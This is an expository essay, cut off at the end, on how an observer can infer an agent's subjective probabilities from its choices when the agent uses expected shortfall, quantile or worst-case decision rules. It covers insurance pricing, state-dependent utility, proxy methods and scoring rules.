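Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 is the special case of rank-dependent utility in which utility is linear in money. According to Laeven and Stadje (2024), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, Yaari objected that under expected utility an agent's attitude to wealth completely determines its attitude to risk, although he considered the two attitudes distinct ("horses of different colors").

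The weighting function for expected shortfall is h(p) = min(p/α, 1). It rises in a straight line until p reaches α and is flat after that, so outcomes in the best 1 − α of cases get no weight. For act A with α = 0.05, h(0.03) = 0.6 and h(1) = 1, so the loss gets a weight of 0.6 and the gain 0.4. Laeven and Stadje use the mirror image of this function, max(γ − (1 − α), 0)/α, where γ is the probability of doing better than some level and the flat stretch is at the start.

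The same formula gives three other rules, each with a different h.

| Rule | h(p) |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | p |
| Expected shortfall | p/α up to α, then 1 |
| Quantile | 0 below τ, then 1 |
| Worst outcome | 1 for every p above 0 |

An agent's choices reveal differences in probability only where h rises. The function h rises everywhere for an expected-utility maximiser, only at τ for a quantile maximiser, and only at zero for a worst-case agent.

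For expected shortfall, h rises throughout the range from 0 to α, so an observer can compare rare disasters without adding a third event. Suppose Ann, with α = 0.05, can choose between an act that loses 1,000 in a fire (1%) and one that loses 1,000 in an earthquake (0.1%). Each pays 100 otherwise. She values the first at −120 and the second at 78. But bets with gains reveal as little as they do for a quantile maximiser.

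*Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) mostly assumes that h is strictly increasing. Under that assumption, the agent always strictly prefers the better prize on the likelier event, so Savage's two-prize bets would rank all events correctly. Expected shortfall falls outside this case because its h has a flat stretch.

*Choquet expected utility*, which David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, generalises rank-dependent utility by replacing h(P(E)) with any capacity v(E). The weight on each outcome is the increase in v when the states yielding that outcome are added to those yielding worse ones. Rank-dependent utility is the case in which v is a function of a probability. For expected shortfall, v(E) = min(P(E)/α, 1).

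### The price of insurance

Suppose Ann's utility is linear in money, and she will lose 1 unit if E happens and nothing otherwise. If P(E) is less than α, the loss takes up P(E) of her worst α of cases, and their average is −P(E)/α. If P(E) is at least α, she loses 1 in all her worst cases, and the average is −1. Full insurance at a price π leaves her with −π in every state, so the most she will pay is

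π(E) = min(P(E)/α, 1).

With α = 0.1 and P(E) = 0.02, she will pay up to 0.2. An analyst who assumes that she maximises expected value will take 0.2 as her probability, which is ten times too high. For any event with a probability of 10% or more, she will pay up to 1, and the analyst will conclude that she is certain of it. If she gives rain a probability of 0.3, the analyst will conclude that she is certain of both rain and dry weather. That contradiction would reveal the mistake, but an analyst who asked only about rare disasters would not encounter it.

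Asking about gains leads to the opposite error. The most Ann will pay for a ticket that pays 1 if E happens is 1 − π(not E), which is zero when E has probability 0.02. The analyst would infer a probability of 20% from the price she will pay for insurance and 0% from the price she will pay for the ticket.

The pari-mutuel model of bookmaking, which comes from horse racing, uses the same formula. P₀(E) is the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if E happens, and the bookmaker sells it for min((1 + δ)P₀(E), 1). Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019), in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, explain that the markup δ covers the bookmaker's costs and leaves a profit. An agent with α = 0.1 prices insurance like a bookmaker with a 900% markup. Pelessoni, Vicig and Zaffalon (2009), in *The Pari-Mutuel Model*, derive expected shortfall, which they call Tail Value at Risk, from this model.

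Ann's insurance prices determine all her other choices too. Take an act that pays 100 in a calm year, loses 100 in a recession and loses 1,000 in a crash. It amounts to a sure 100, minus 200 in a recession or crash, minus a further 900 in a crash. Under any Choquet rule with linear utility, the values of such nested parts add up, so the act is worth

100 − 200·π(recession or crash) − 900·π(crash).

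Any act with finitely many outcomes can be broken down this way. So if two agents would pay the same price as each other to insure against each event, they rank all acts the same way, even if their beliefs differ.

### Recovering P and α

For two events less likely than α, the ratio of the insurance prices equals the ratio of the probabilities. If Ann will pay 0.1 to insure against a fire and 0.01 against an earthquake, the observer can infer that she thinks the fire is ten times as likely, even without knowing α. But the observer can't infer the probabilities themselves from the two prices, because Ann might give the events 1% and 0.1% with α = 0.1, or 5% and 0.5% with α = 0.5.

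To find the level, the observer divides the whole world into small events and adds up the prices. If there are fifty equally likely events and α = 0.1, each has probability 0.02 and costs 0.2 to insure against, so the prices sum to 10. The probabilities must sum to 1, and each price is its event's probability divided by α, so the total is 1/α. Each event's probability is then its price divided by the total. Liebrich and Wang (2025), in *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals*, give the same formula for any event B divided into small pieces A₁, …, Aₙ:

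P(B) = α · [π(A₁) + … + π(Aₙ)].

Unlike the cells in Savage's proof, the pieces need not be equally likely, but each must have a probability below α. Liebrich and Wang point out that nobody can know in advance how small the pieces must be, because that depends on the agent's probabilities and α, which are both unknown. They therefore treat the splitting as a limiting process. An observer who already knows that the agent uses expected shortfall can check afterwards whether a piece is small enough, since this is true exactly when its price is below 1.

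Liebrich and Wang's general method also covers many other rules that depend only on an act's distribution. The method takes every additive measure that assigns no event more than Ann's price for insuring against it, then finds the smallest additive measure that is at least as large as all of these. For Ann, this bound is P/α. For other rules, the bound is also a multiple of the agent's probability if it exists and is not zero. For quantiles it is zero, so Liebrich and Wang modify the procedure. They have in mind a regulator who prescribes expected shortfall to a bank without knowing the bank's internal probabilities, though they stress that their results are purely theoretical.

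The method also helps distinguish expected shortfall from steep utility. An agent with the utility function −e^(−x/k) and k = 0.238 would pay about 0.2 to insure against each of the fifty events, or 10 in total. If the observer splits each event into ten, the total stays at 10 for expected shortfall but rises to about 14.7 for this agent, and further splitting brings it close to 15.7. For both agents, each event's share of the total approaches its probability. An observer who confused the two rules would misjudge the agent's caution but could still get its beliefs right.

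Liebrich (2022), in *Are reference measures of law-invariant functionals unique?*, proves that two different probabilities cannot fit an expected-shortfall agent's choices equally well if both are finely divisible. Suppose that Ann treats acts alike whenever they have the same distribution under P, and also whenever they have the same distribution under a different probability R. Some event then has different probabilities under the two, say 0.3 under P and 0.35 under R. She must treat a loss on it like the same loss on any event with P = 0.3, and also like the same loss on any event with R = 0.35, including one with probability 0.35 under both. She therefore does not distinguish 0.3 from 0.35. Repeating this step extends her indifference to all events that are neither null nor certain. Among rules that never penalise an act for having better outcomes, only those that depend solely on the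 best and worst outcomes behave like this, and expected shortfall with a positive α is not one of them.

### Three states again

In a world with only a few states, the observer may not be able to make the pieces small enough. Suppose Ann has α = 0.1 and assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to a calm year, a recession and a crash. Ben has α = 0.5 and assigns them probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05.

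| Event | Ann's probability | Ann's price | Ben's probability | Ben's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm year | 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| recession | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| crash | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| recession or crash | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| calm year or recession | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| calm year or crash | 0.96 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

All their prices agree, and so do all their choices. If an act pays x in a calm year, y in a recession and z in a crash, both of them value it at

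x − 0.4·max(x − y, 0) − 0.1·max(x − z, 0).

For example, Ann and Ben both value the act that pays 100, −100 and −1,000 at −90. Ann gets this figure by averaging over her worst 10% of cases, and Ben by averaging over his worst 50%. Half the cases in each average are calm years.

The same formula fits any α up to 2/3, with probabilities of 0.4α for a recession, 0.1α for a crash and 1 − 0.5α for a calm year, so the probability of a crash could be anything from just above zero to about 6.7%. The observer can still tell that a recession is four times as likely as a crash, whereas a quantile maximiser's choices in three states may not even show which of the two is more likely. If the observer knows α from another source, they can work out all three probabilities from these prices.

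Both agents consider a calm year more likely than α, so both will pay the full 1 to insure against it, and the observer cannot infer from the price how much more likely than α they think it is. The observer can split the calm year into less likely events by tossing a coin that both agents regard as fair and independent of the economy, and offering insurance against events such as "a calm year and two heads".

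| Coin tosses | Pieces of the calm year | Ann's price per piece | Ann's total | Ben's price per piece | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.375 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.188 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.594 | 10 | 0.094 | 2 |

The totals include 0.5 for the recession and the crash. One toss is enough to tell the two agents apart and determine Ben's beliefs completely. After that toss, his prices are all below 1 and sum to 2, so his α is 0.5 and he gives a crash a probability of 0.1/2 = 0.05. Ann's prices are all below 1 only after four tosses. They then sum to 10, which means she gives a crash a probability of 0.01.

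Knowing only that an agent is probabilistically sophisticated would help even less in a small world. Liebrich and Wang describe a world with two states, whose probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and an agent that cares only about its outcome in the second state. No two different acts have the same distribution in this world, so the agent trivially treats acts with the same distribution alike. That makes it probabilistically sophisticated by the usual definition, even though it ignores a state with probability 2/3.

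### Which axioms derive the probability

The main axiomatisations of expected shortfall take P as given. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) credits Wang and Zitikis with the first economic axioms for it. Wang and Zitikis's central axiom, *no reward for concentration*, requires that when the worst cases of several holdings fall in the same event, their combined risk equals the sum of their separate risks. Han and colleagues consider this strong and replace it with *concentration aversion*, which requires only that the agent never regard holdings as safer because their worst cases coincide. This axiom alone implies that the measure of risk is some function of expected shortfall and the mean. Expected shortfall is the only such measure that is also monotone, satisfies a continuity condition, and changes by exactly the amount of any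 sure sum added. Both sets of axioms apply to random payoffs under a fixed P, so they justify a way of measuring risk but don't show how to discover anyone's beliefs.

Quiggin and Yaari likewise assumed known probabilities. Laeven and Stadje extend rank-dependent utility to cases where the agent knows only some of the probabilities, and their theory allows weighting functions with flat stretches. They derive the agent's utility, its weighting function and an index of how seriously it takes each possible probability for the unknown part, but they take as given the probabilities that the weighting function transforms.

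Two theorems that derive a probability from choices exclude many or all expected-shortfall agents. Machina and Schmeidler keep Savage's axiom of stable tastes, which expected shortfall violates whenever α is below 1. Chew and Sagi's theorem works only when α is at least one half. In Liebrich's summary, one of their axioms requires that if A and B are exchangeable, and C is a non-null event that overlaps neither, then "A or C" is strictly more likely than B. Suppose α = 0.1 and A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.05. As with a quantile maximiser, disjoint events are exchangeable if each has probability at least α. B is therefore exchangeable with both A and "A or C", which violates the axiom.

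An observer can still derive P in two steps. The first is to derive a capacity from Schmeidler's axioms, or a set of priors from Gilboa and Schmeidler's, without assuming any probability for the states. Laeven and Stadje point out that both theories, in their original form, require the agent to maximise expected utility when it knows the chances. An expected-shortfall agent does not do this, but the version of the multiple-priors axioms for Savage's acts, by Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, avoids the problem. For an expected-shortfall agent, the resulting set contains every Q whose density relative to P is at most 1/α. If events are finely divisible, the observer can then find P and α by adding up the insurance prices of small events. Each price is the highest probability that any prior in the set gives to the event.

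### Is the belief 2% or 20%?

When α = 0.1 and P(E) = 0.02, Ann's belief could be P, which gives E a probability of 2%, or the tilted probability Q she uses to evaluate a loss on E, which gives it 20%.

Some authors interpret the tilt as part of what the agent believes. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) describes the weighting function as "the perception of probabilities", which suggests that E seems more likely to Ann than it is. But the weight on E depends on what she stands to win or lose, and how likely she thinks her factory is to burn down should not depend on whether she has insured it. The weight is 0.2 if E brings her worst loss and 0 if E brings her only gain. If some other event with probability 0.09 brings an even worse loss, her tail has room for only another 1% of cases, and the weight on E falls to 0.1.

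Singh and colleagues suggest instead that the agent is uncertain about the true probability, and that the whole set of Qs represents this uncertainty. This avoids the difficulty, because the set is the same for every act and gives E probabilities from 0 to 20%. But an agent with this uncertainty would treat known chances differently. It would pay 0.2 to insure against E but only 0.02 to insure against a loss with a stated chance of 2%, whereas an expected-shortfall agent pays 0.2 for both. Ann has no reason to doubt the stated chance, so her price for insuring against that loss reflects caution. The simplest explanation of her price for E is the same caution combined with a belief of 2%.

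Researchers who study similar rules also tend to keep P separate. Corsato and colleagues allow P₀ to be a known or "true" probability that differs from the bookmaker's prices. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that give extra weight to outcomes worse than the act's value. Such an agent also takes the lowest expected utility over a set of tilted probabilities, each of which multiplies the odds of some event by 1 + β. With β = 11.25, it too would pay 0.2 to insure against an event with probability 0.02. Bellini and colleagues describe the tilted probability as representing the agent's "fears", as if a hostile Nature had sabotaged the odds. Their framework includes P from the start but allows it to be subjective.

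P also changes with evidence and not with caution, as a belief should. Suppose Ann becomes richer and starts averaging over the worst 50% of cases instead of the worst 10%. Her price for insuring against E falls from 0.2 to 0.04, although she has learned nothing about E. If she instead learns that E is half as likely as she thought, her price falls to 0.1. The tilted probability changes in both cases, but P changes only in the second. An observer who sees her prices for fine events can tell which has happened, because the sum of those prices over the whole world falls from 10 to 2 in the first case and stays at 10 in the second.

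All this assumes that Ann uses the same α for every kind of event. She might be more cautious about fires than about the stock market, with α = 0.1 for fires and 0.5 for the market. The observer can test for this by dividing the world finely by what happens to the factory, and then separately by what happens to the market. If the prices sum to 10 for the factory and 2 for the market, expected shortfall with a single P and a single α cannot explain her choices.

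## One pattern of choice, several beliefs

Each uniqueness result so far assumes a form of decision rule. Savage's theorem finds the only probability with which an expected utility maximiser would make the agent's choices, and Rostek's finds the only one with which a quantile maximiser would. Neither rules out a different belief combined with a different rule. The general argument has three premises:

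1. An agent's choices depend on its beliefs, its tastes and the rule by which it combines them.
2. The observer sees only the choices.
3. Another belief, combined with other tastes or another rule, would have produced the same choices.

Choices therefore determine a single belief only if the observer assumes something about the agent's tastes and its decision rule. Premise 3 is easy to establish for one choice, but much harder to establish for all the choices an agent could make. Some philosophers reject Premise 1, though it looks obvious, because they think beliefs are just patterns of preference.

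### Three explanations of a refusal

Ann turns down a gamble that would cost her L if her factory burned down this year and pay her G if it did not. She may think a fire is likely. She may think it unlikely but find the loss so painful that refusing still maximises her expected utility. Or she may judge gambles by their worst outcomes.

Let p be her probability of a fire, and let refusing be worth 0. If she maximises expected value, she refuses when (1 − p)G − pL is negative, which means that p is above G/(G + L). If she uses expected shortfall and p is below α, her worst cases consist of the fire and a further α − p of cases without one. Their average is

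[(α − p)G − pL] / α,

which is negative when p is above αG/(G + L). A quantile maximiser refuses as soon as p reaches τ, whatever the stakes, because the gamble's quantile is then −L.

With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the cutoffs for p are as follows.

| Gamble | Expected value | Expected shortfall | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 5 or lose 95 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Gain 50 or lose 50 | 50% | 5% | 5% |

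If Ann refuses the first gamble, an observer who assumes that she maximises expected value will conclude that she thinks a fire is at least 5% likely. But if she uses expected shortfall, she might think it is only 0.6% likely. A steep utility function can produce any cutoff. For example, an expected utility maximiser who minds losing 95 as much as an expected value maximiser would mind losing 995 also has a cutoff of 0.5%.

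Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, shows that refusing one gamble implies little about other gambles when the observer knows neither the agent's beliefs nor its utilities. Suppose a risk-averse expected utility maximiser refuses a gamble at every level of wealth in some range. This commits her to refusing a second gamble on the same event throughout that range only when its loss is at least as large and its gain per unit of loss is no greater. So if Ann refuses to risk 95 to gain 5, she must also refuse to risk 190 to gain 10, but she might still risk 50 to gain 2, even though that ratio is worse. She might be almost sure that there will be no fire and dread only losses above 50. An observer who assumed a quantile rule would infer far more from the same refusal, namely that Ann would not risk a cent on the factory's survival to gain a million.

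Varying the stakes can rule out some explanations. If Ann refuses to risk 95 for 5 but agrees to risk 50 for 50, she is not a quantile maximiser with any fixed τ, because both gambles lose in the same event. If she and the observer also agree on the chance of a fire, two gambles can separate all three rules in the table. Suppose they both put it at 2%, and the observer offers one gamble that risks 95 for 5 and another that risks 99 for 1. An expected value maximiser accepts only the first, the expected-shortfall agent refuses both, and the quantile maximiser accepts both. Researchers have varied the stakes for language models too. But telling the agent the chance may not be enough. Whitmeyer asks why the probabilities that govern a person's choices should be the ones an experimenter announces.

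An observer who does not know Ann's belief cannot tell whether she uses expected value or expected shortfall, however the stakes in this kind of gamble vary. The three agents below make the same choices for every G and L when they lose in a fire, but their choices differ for some G and L when they gain in one.

| Agent | Probability of a fire | Accepts losing L in a fire and gaining G otherwise | Accepts gaining G in a fire and losing L otherwise |
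|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 20% | if G > L/4 | if G > 4L |
| Expected utility, each unit lost counting 12.25 times | 2% | if G > L/4 | if G > 600L, roughly |
| Expected shortfall, α = 0.1 | 2% | if G > L/4 | never |

Only the first agent would risk 5 to gain 95 in a fire. The first two would risk 1 to gain 1,000, but the third would refuse even that, because its worst 10% of cases contain no fires. So gambles in both directions distinguish these three agents, and premise 3 fails for them. The comparison assumes that a fire matters to Ann only through the money she wins or loses on the gamble.

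### When money is worth more in some states

An expected utility maximiser might also give a fire a probability of 2%, but value money 12.25 times as much after a fire because she would need it to rebuild. Unlike the second agent in the table, she gives this extra weight to gains as well as losses. She accepts a loss of L in a fire for a gain of G otherwise if 0.98G > 0.02 × 12.25 × L, which again means G > L/4. She accepts a loss of L without a fire for a gain of G in one if G > 4L. She therefore makes the same choices about these and all other acts as the agent who gives a fire a probability of 20%.

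This is an example of *state-dependent utility*. For any two probabilities p and q that give every state a positive chance,

p(s)·u(x) = q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·u(x).

Two agents therefore give every act the same expected utility if one has probability p and utility u, and the other has probability q and a utility in each state s of p(s)/q(s) times u. Ann's choices would also fit a 0.1% probability of fire, if money were worth about 250 times as much to her after a fire. So Premise 3 holds for expected utility, however many choices the observer sees.

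The problem affects even Ramsey's starting point, an event with probability ½. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes an agent that is always indifferent to swapping two prizes between an event and its complement. This indifference fits a probability of ½ if prizes are worth the same whether or not the event happens, but it fits a probability of 1/3 equally well if they are worth twice as much when it happens. Robert Aumann raised the issue in letters to Savage. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) recounts that Savage took the problem seriously but replied that he was "willing to live with it" as long as nobody had a better answer.

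Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependence. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) adapts an example from those letters, in which Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes equally likely, and his utility for a sum x is x if she lives but √x if she dies, because he would become more cautious without her. He can bet on her death, or on an event with probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100 he prefers the second bet, which has an expected utility of 10, against 5 for the first. For a prize of 9 he prefers to bet on her death, because the expected utilities are then 0.9 for the second bet and 1.5 for the first. This violates P4, the axiom that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event someone prefers to bet on, so an observer can detect the problem from his choices.

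In another version, Mr Smith would turn to prayer if she died, and would then rather have less money than more. He therefore prefers a bet on something impossible to a bet on her death, which violates P3, the axiom of stable tastes. If money were instead worth half as much to him after her death, he would satisfy every axiom, but Savage's method would assign her death a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

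Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, propose a further test. If bets on one event place an outcome midway in value between two others, bets on another event should do the same. The cautious Mr Smith would fail this test, but the last Mr Smith would pass, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same number does not change which outcome is midway between two others. Observing how often an agent makes each choice does not help either. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions*, proves that even repeated choices with a random element determine only the product of weight and utility, unless the observer can measure utility separately.

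The direction of the error depends on how the catastrophe changes the value of money. The observer will overestimate the probability an agent assigns to a fire if money is worth more to the agent after one, and underestimate the probability it assigns to a disaster that money cannot repair, if money would then be nearly worthless. Baccelli imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she would not care what payoff she received if it happened. Her choices therefore don't depend on that payoff, which makes his victory a null event, and Savage's method implies that she considers it impossible. An observer could make the same mistake about a worst-case agent, whose choices reveal only which events it considers possible.

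### Can choices settle the matter?

Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, holds that the uniqueness of Savage's probability depends on a "convention" that utility does not depend on the state. The axioms do not imply this convention, and it has no consequences for choice. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, therefore add another source of evidence, the preferences the agent would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with them.

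The observer could ask Ann to suppose that the chance of a fire is 50%, and to say how much she would need to gain if there is no fire to accept losing L if there is one. If she would accept any gain above L, money has the same value to her in both states, and her actual choices imply a probability of 20%. If she would accept only gains above 12.25L, money is worth 12.25 times as much to her after a fire, and the same choices imply 2%.

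Tsakas considers such methods cumbersome because they rely on hypothetical choices. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Jacques Drèze had proposed instead using evidence from agents that can influence the event, as Ann could by installing sprinklers. Some theorists concluded that beliefs can be inferred from choices only when agents have such influence.

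Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld illustrate the problem with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. One unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1 and two units in state 2. The table gives the losses from two decisions, measured in each currency.

| Decision | First currency, state 1 | First currency, state 2 | Second currency, state 1 | Second currency, state 2 |
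|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

An agent that minimises its worst loss chooses b if it counts losses in the first currency and a if it counts them in the second. An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice in either currency, but the inferred probabilities would depend on which currency the observer assumed to have a constant value. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld concluded that the methods of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage cannot measure an agent's beliefs when its values depend on the state.

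The example is awkward for anyone recommending a worst-case rule, because the recommendation depends on the unit. But it helps an observer, who can learn from the agent's choice which unit has a constant value for the agent. Baccelli argued in 2019 that rules other than expected utility are generally less exposed to the problem for this reason. Such rules weight the states differently for different acts, so an alternative belief would usually require adjusting utility differently for each act, not just for each state.

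Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, illustrates this with an extremely cautious agent that buys health insurance. The agent compares only its utility if injured with its utility if healthy, and buys enough cover to make the two equal. Its purchase therefore shows which amounts of money in the two states give it equal utility. Mononen describes the failure to identify beliefs as a "knife-edge case" that arises because expected utility is linear.

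Expected shortfall works similarly. Suppose Ann believes a fire has a 2% probability and has α = 0.1, so that a fire gets a weight of 20% when it is the worse state for her and 0 when it is the better one. She will have 100 if there is no fire. If money has the same value in both states, she cares about extra money after a fire only until she would have 100 there too. If money is worth five times as much after a fire, she stops caring at 20. A fire might also be bad in itself, regardless of how much money she had, which would also move the switching point. The observer can separate the two effects by finding the switching point at two levels of wealth.

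The method fails if a fire would be so bad that no sum on offer could make up for it. The fire is then always the worse state, so it always gets a weight of 20%. In bets on the fire alone, including bets that pay out if it happens, Ann makes the same choices as an expected value maximiser who gives the fire a probability of 20%. The gambles in the earlier table therefore no longer separate the two agents.

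Mononen proves that choices identify both the set of priors and the state-dependent utilities when the set is full-dimensional, which roughly means that the agent is unsure of the relative likelihood of any two states. If there are finitely many states, all with positive probability, the set of tilted probabilities for expected shortfall meets this condition whenever α is below 1. But Mononen, like Gilboa and Schmeidler, assumes that agents maximize expected utility when the chances are known, which excludes expected-shortfall agents. Baccelli's theorem doesn't cover them either, because it requires every prior the agent uses to give every state a positive probability, and expected shortfall gives some states no weight.

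Baccelli calls the result "limited good news". It assumes that the utility of an outcome in a given state does not depend on the act that produced it. His *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) returns to the possibility that it does. The sets of priors that the method recovers also reflect the agent's caution as well as its beliefs. The problem remains unsolved for expected utility, which many theorists regard as the standard of rational choice.

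### Tsakas's proxy

Tsakas uses ordinary choices but adds a second uncertain question, the *proxy*, in which the agent has no stake of its own. In his example, a man with Guillain-Barré syndrome is completely paralysed and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she gives his recovery a probability of 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers.

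Suppose the man then enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The observer asks his wife how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. The observer pays her for the accuracy of the first answer only if he recovers, and of the second only if he stays paralysed. She is therefore paid for each answer in only one state of his health, so the value she puts on money in that state does not distort that answer.

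She answers 80% and 40%. If x is her probability that he will recover, not knowing which treatment he got, then

0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5,

and x must be 0.25. This determines her probability for every combination.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Her belief before the trial equals her belief given that he gets the placebo, which is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. Her choice about insurance then implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

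The calculation depends on four conditions. The wife must not care which treatment he got once she knows whether he has recovered. Learning that he got the placebo must leave her original belief unchanged. She must accept that the chance of getting the drug is 50%. And she must think the drug makes some difference to his recovery, because otherwise both her answers would be 50% and any value of x would fit. Choices can test only this last condition, and only if the first holds.

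Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics. The observer still must make an assumption, but can choose a question for which that assumption is plausible. If the wife worries about side effects of the drug, the observer could ask about a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is known to affect recovery. The observer could also make a proxy by mixing real doctors' predictions with random ones, then asking how likely a particular prediction is to be real.

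The method removes an assumption about the wife's tastes but still assumes that she maximises expected utility. If she instead judged the payments by their worst outcomes, her answers of 80% and 40% might not be her probabilities.

### Does preference define belief or only measure it?

The argument so far assumes that Ann has one real belief and that the observer's task is to find it, a view Neth calls *realism*. On the rival view, *constructivism*, which he attributes to Savage, a statement about Ann's probability of rain only describes her preferences. Constructivists therefore reject premise 1. They can reply that "20%" and "2%, with money worth 12.25 times as much after a fire" are two descriptions of the same preferences, and that choosing the one with constant utility is like choosing a unit of measurement. The example of the two currencies makes this reply harder to accept, because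 someone has to decide which currency has a constant value, and Ann's "belief" changes with that decision.

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that the same choices can be described with different beliefs if the decision rule changes too, even when utilities stay the same. An agent that maximises expected utility with probabilities p makes the same choices as one that has degrees of belief b(E) = 9p(E) + 1 and maximises the sum of (b − 1)/9 times utility. On this scale b is 1 for an impossible event and 10 for a certain one, but it does not add up as a probability should. If Ann gives a fire a probability of 2%, b is 1.18 for a fire and 9.82 for no fire, which sum to 11 instead of the 10 for a certain event. So a theorem that an agent *can* be described as having probabilities does not show that its degrees of belief are probabilities.

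One answer is that b is p on another scale, since both rank all events in the same order. This fits an intermediate position that Neth favours, in which the ranking of events is psychologically real and the numbers are only a way of describing it. This seems to answer Zynda's example well, but it does not solve the problem of state-dependent utility, which can change the ranking too. The wife's choice about insurance fits either a belief that her husband will probably recover or a belief that he probably will not, depending on how much she values money in each state.

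Eriksson and Hájek (2007) argued against constructivism with the example of a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He can surely think that rain is more likely than snow, yet he has no preferences that could define this belief. Constructivists could deny that he has beliefs, or appeal to what he would prefer if he wanted something, but a monk with desires might also have different beliefs. Neth points out that realists avoid this difficulty because they can say that the monk has probabilities that nobody can discover from his preferences. Worst-case agents, whose choices hide most of what they believe, are a less extreme case. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, without defining it in terms of anything else.

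Meacham and Weisberg argued in 2011 that theorems like Savage's can neither define degrees of belief nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. Real people violate the axioms, so a definition based on the axioms gives them no degrees of belief. Neth explains that the advice to maximise expected utility also becomes useless, because anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already follows it. His weaker axioms make the advice useful again, because someone can satisfy them without maximising expected utility. Similarly, given Rostek's theorem, it makes sense to tell a quantile maximiser that, by her own probabilities, she is ignoring a 3% chance of ruin.

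Realists still have to explain what evidence, beyond the choices themselves, would show which belief the agent holds. One possibility is how the agent responds to information. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. An information campaign would help if people believe that only reckless drivers have accidents, but not if they find seat belts uncomfortable. Ann's two descriptions also predict different responses to information. Suppose she learns that one in fifty factories like hers burns down each year, and adopts that figure as her own probability. If she previously believed 20%, she will start accepting gambles she used to refuse. If she already believed 2%, her choices will stay the same. Learning only that some warning sign is twice as likely before a fire would not tell the two descriptions apart, because it doubles the odds of a fire under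 both and so changes her choices in the same way.

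## Procedures for eliciting beliefs from a tail-avoiding agent

To find out how likely someone thinks a fire is, experimenters usually ask for a probability and pay more for a more accurate answer. These payment schemes assume that the person maximises expected utility, or at least that she values every increase in the chance of a prize. Agents that guard against bad outcomes often don't meet even the weaker assumption.

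The examples below use three versions of Ann: a quantile maximiser with τ = 0.05, an expected-shortfall agent with α = 0.1 and linear utility, and a worst-case agent. Each values money the same whether or not the event happens. Without that assumption, the observer would also need something like Tsakas's proxy.

### The quadratic scoring rule

A *scoring rule* converts a reported probability into a payment that depends on what happens. The quadratic rule, which Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, traces to Brier in 1950, deducts the square of the error. If Ann reports r, she receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. With a belief of p, her expected payment is

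p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²).

The slope of this expression in r is 2(p − r), so an agent that maximises expected value does best to report exactly p.

Risk aversion pulls reported probabilities toward ½. With a top payment of $100, a report of ¾ earns either $93.75 or $43.75, while a report of ½ earns $75 whatever happens. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) compares that sure $75 to a magnet. In an example from *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012), a moderately risk-averse expected utility maximiser reports 0.34 when she believes the probability is 0.3, and 0.66 when she believes it is 0.7.

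Tail-avoiding agents distort their reports much more.

| True belief | Expected value | Quantile (τ = 0.05) | Expected shortfall (α = 0.1) | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

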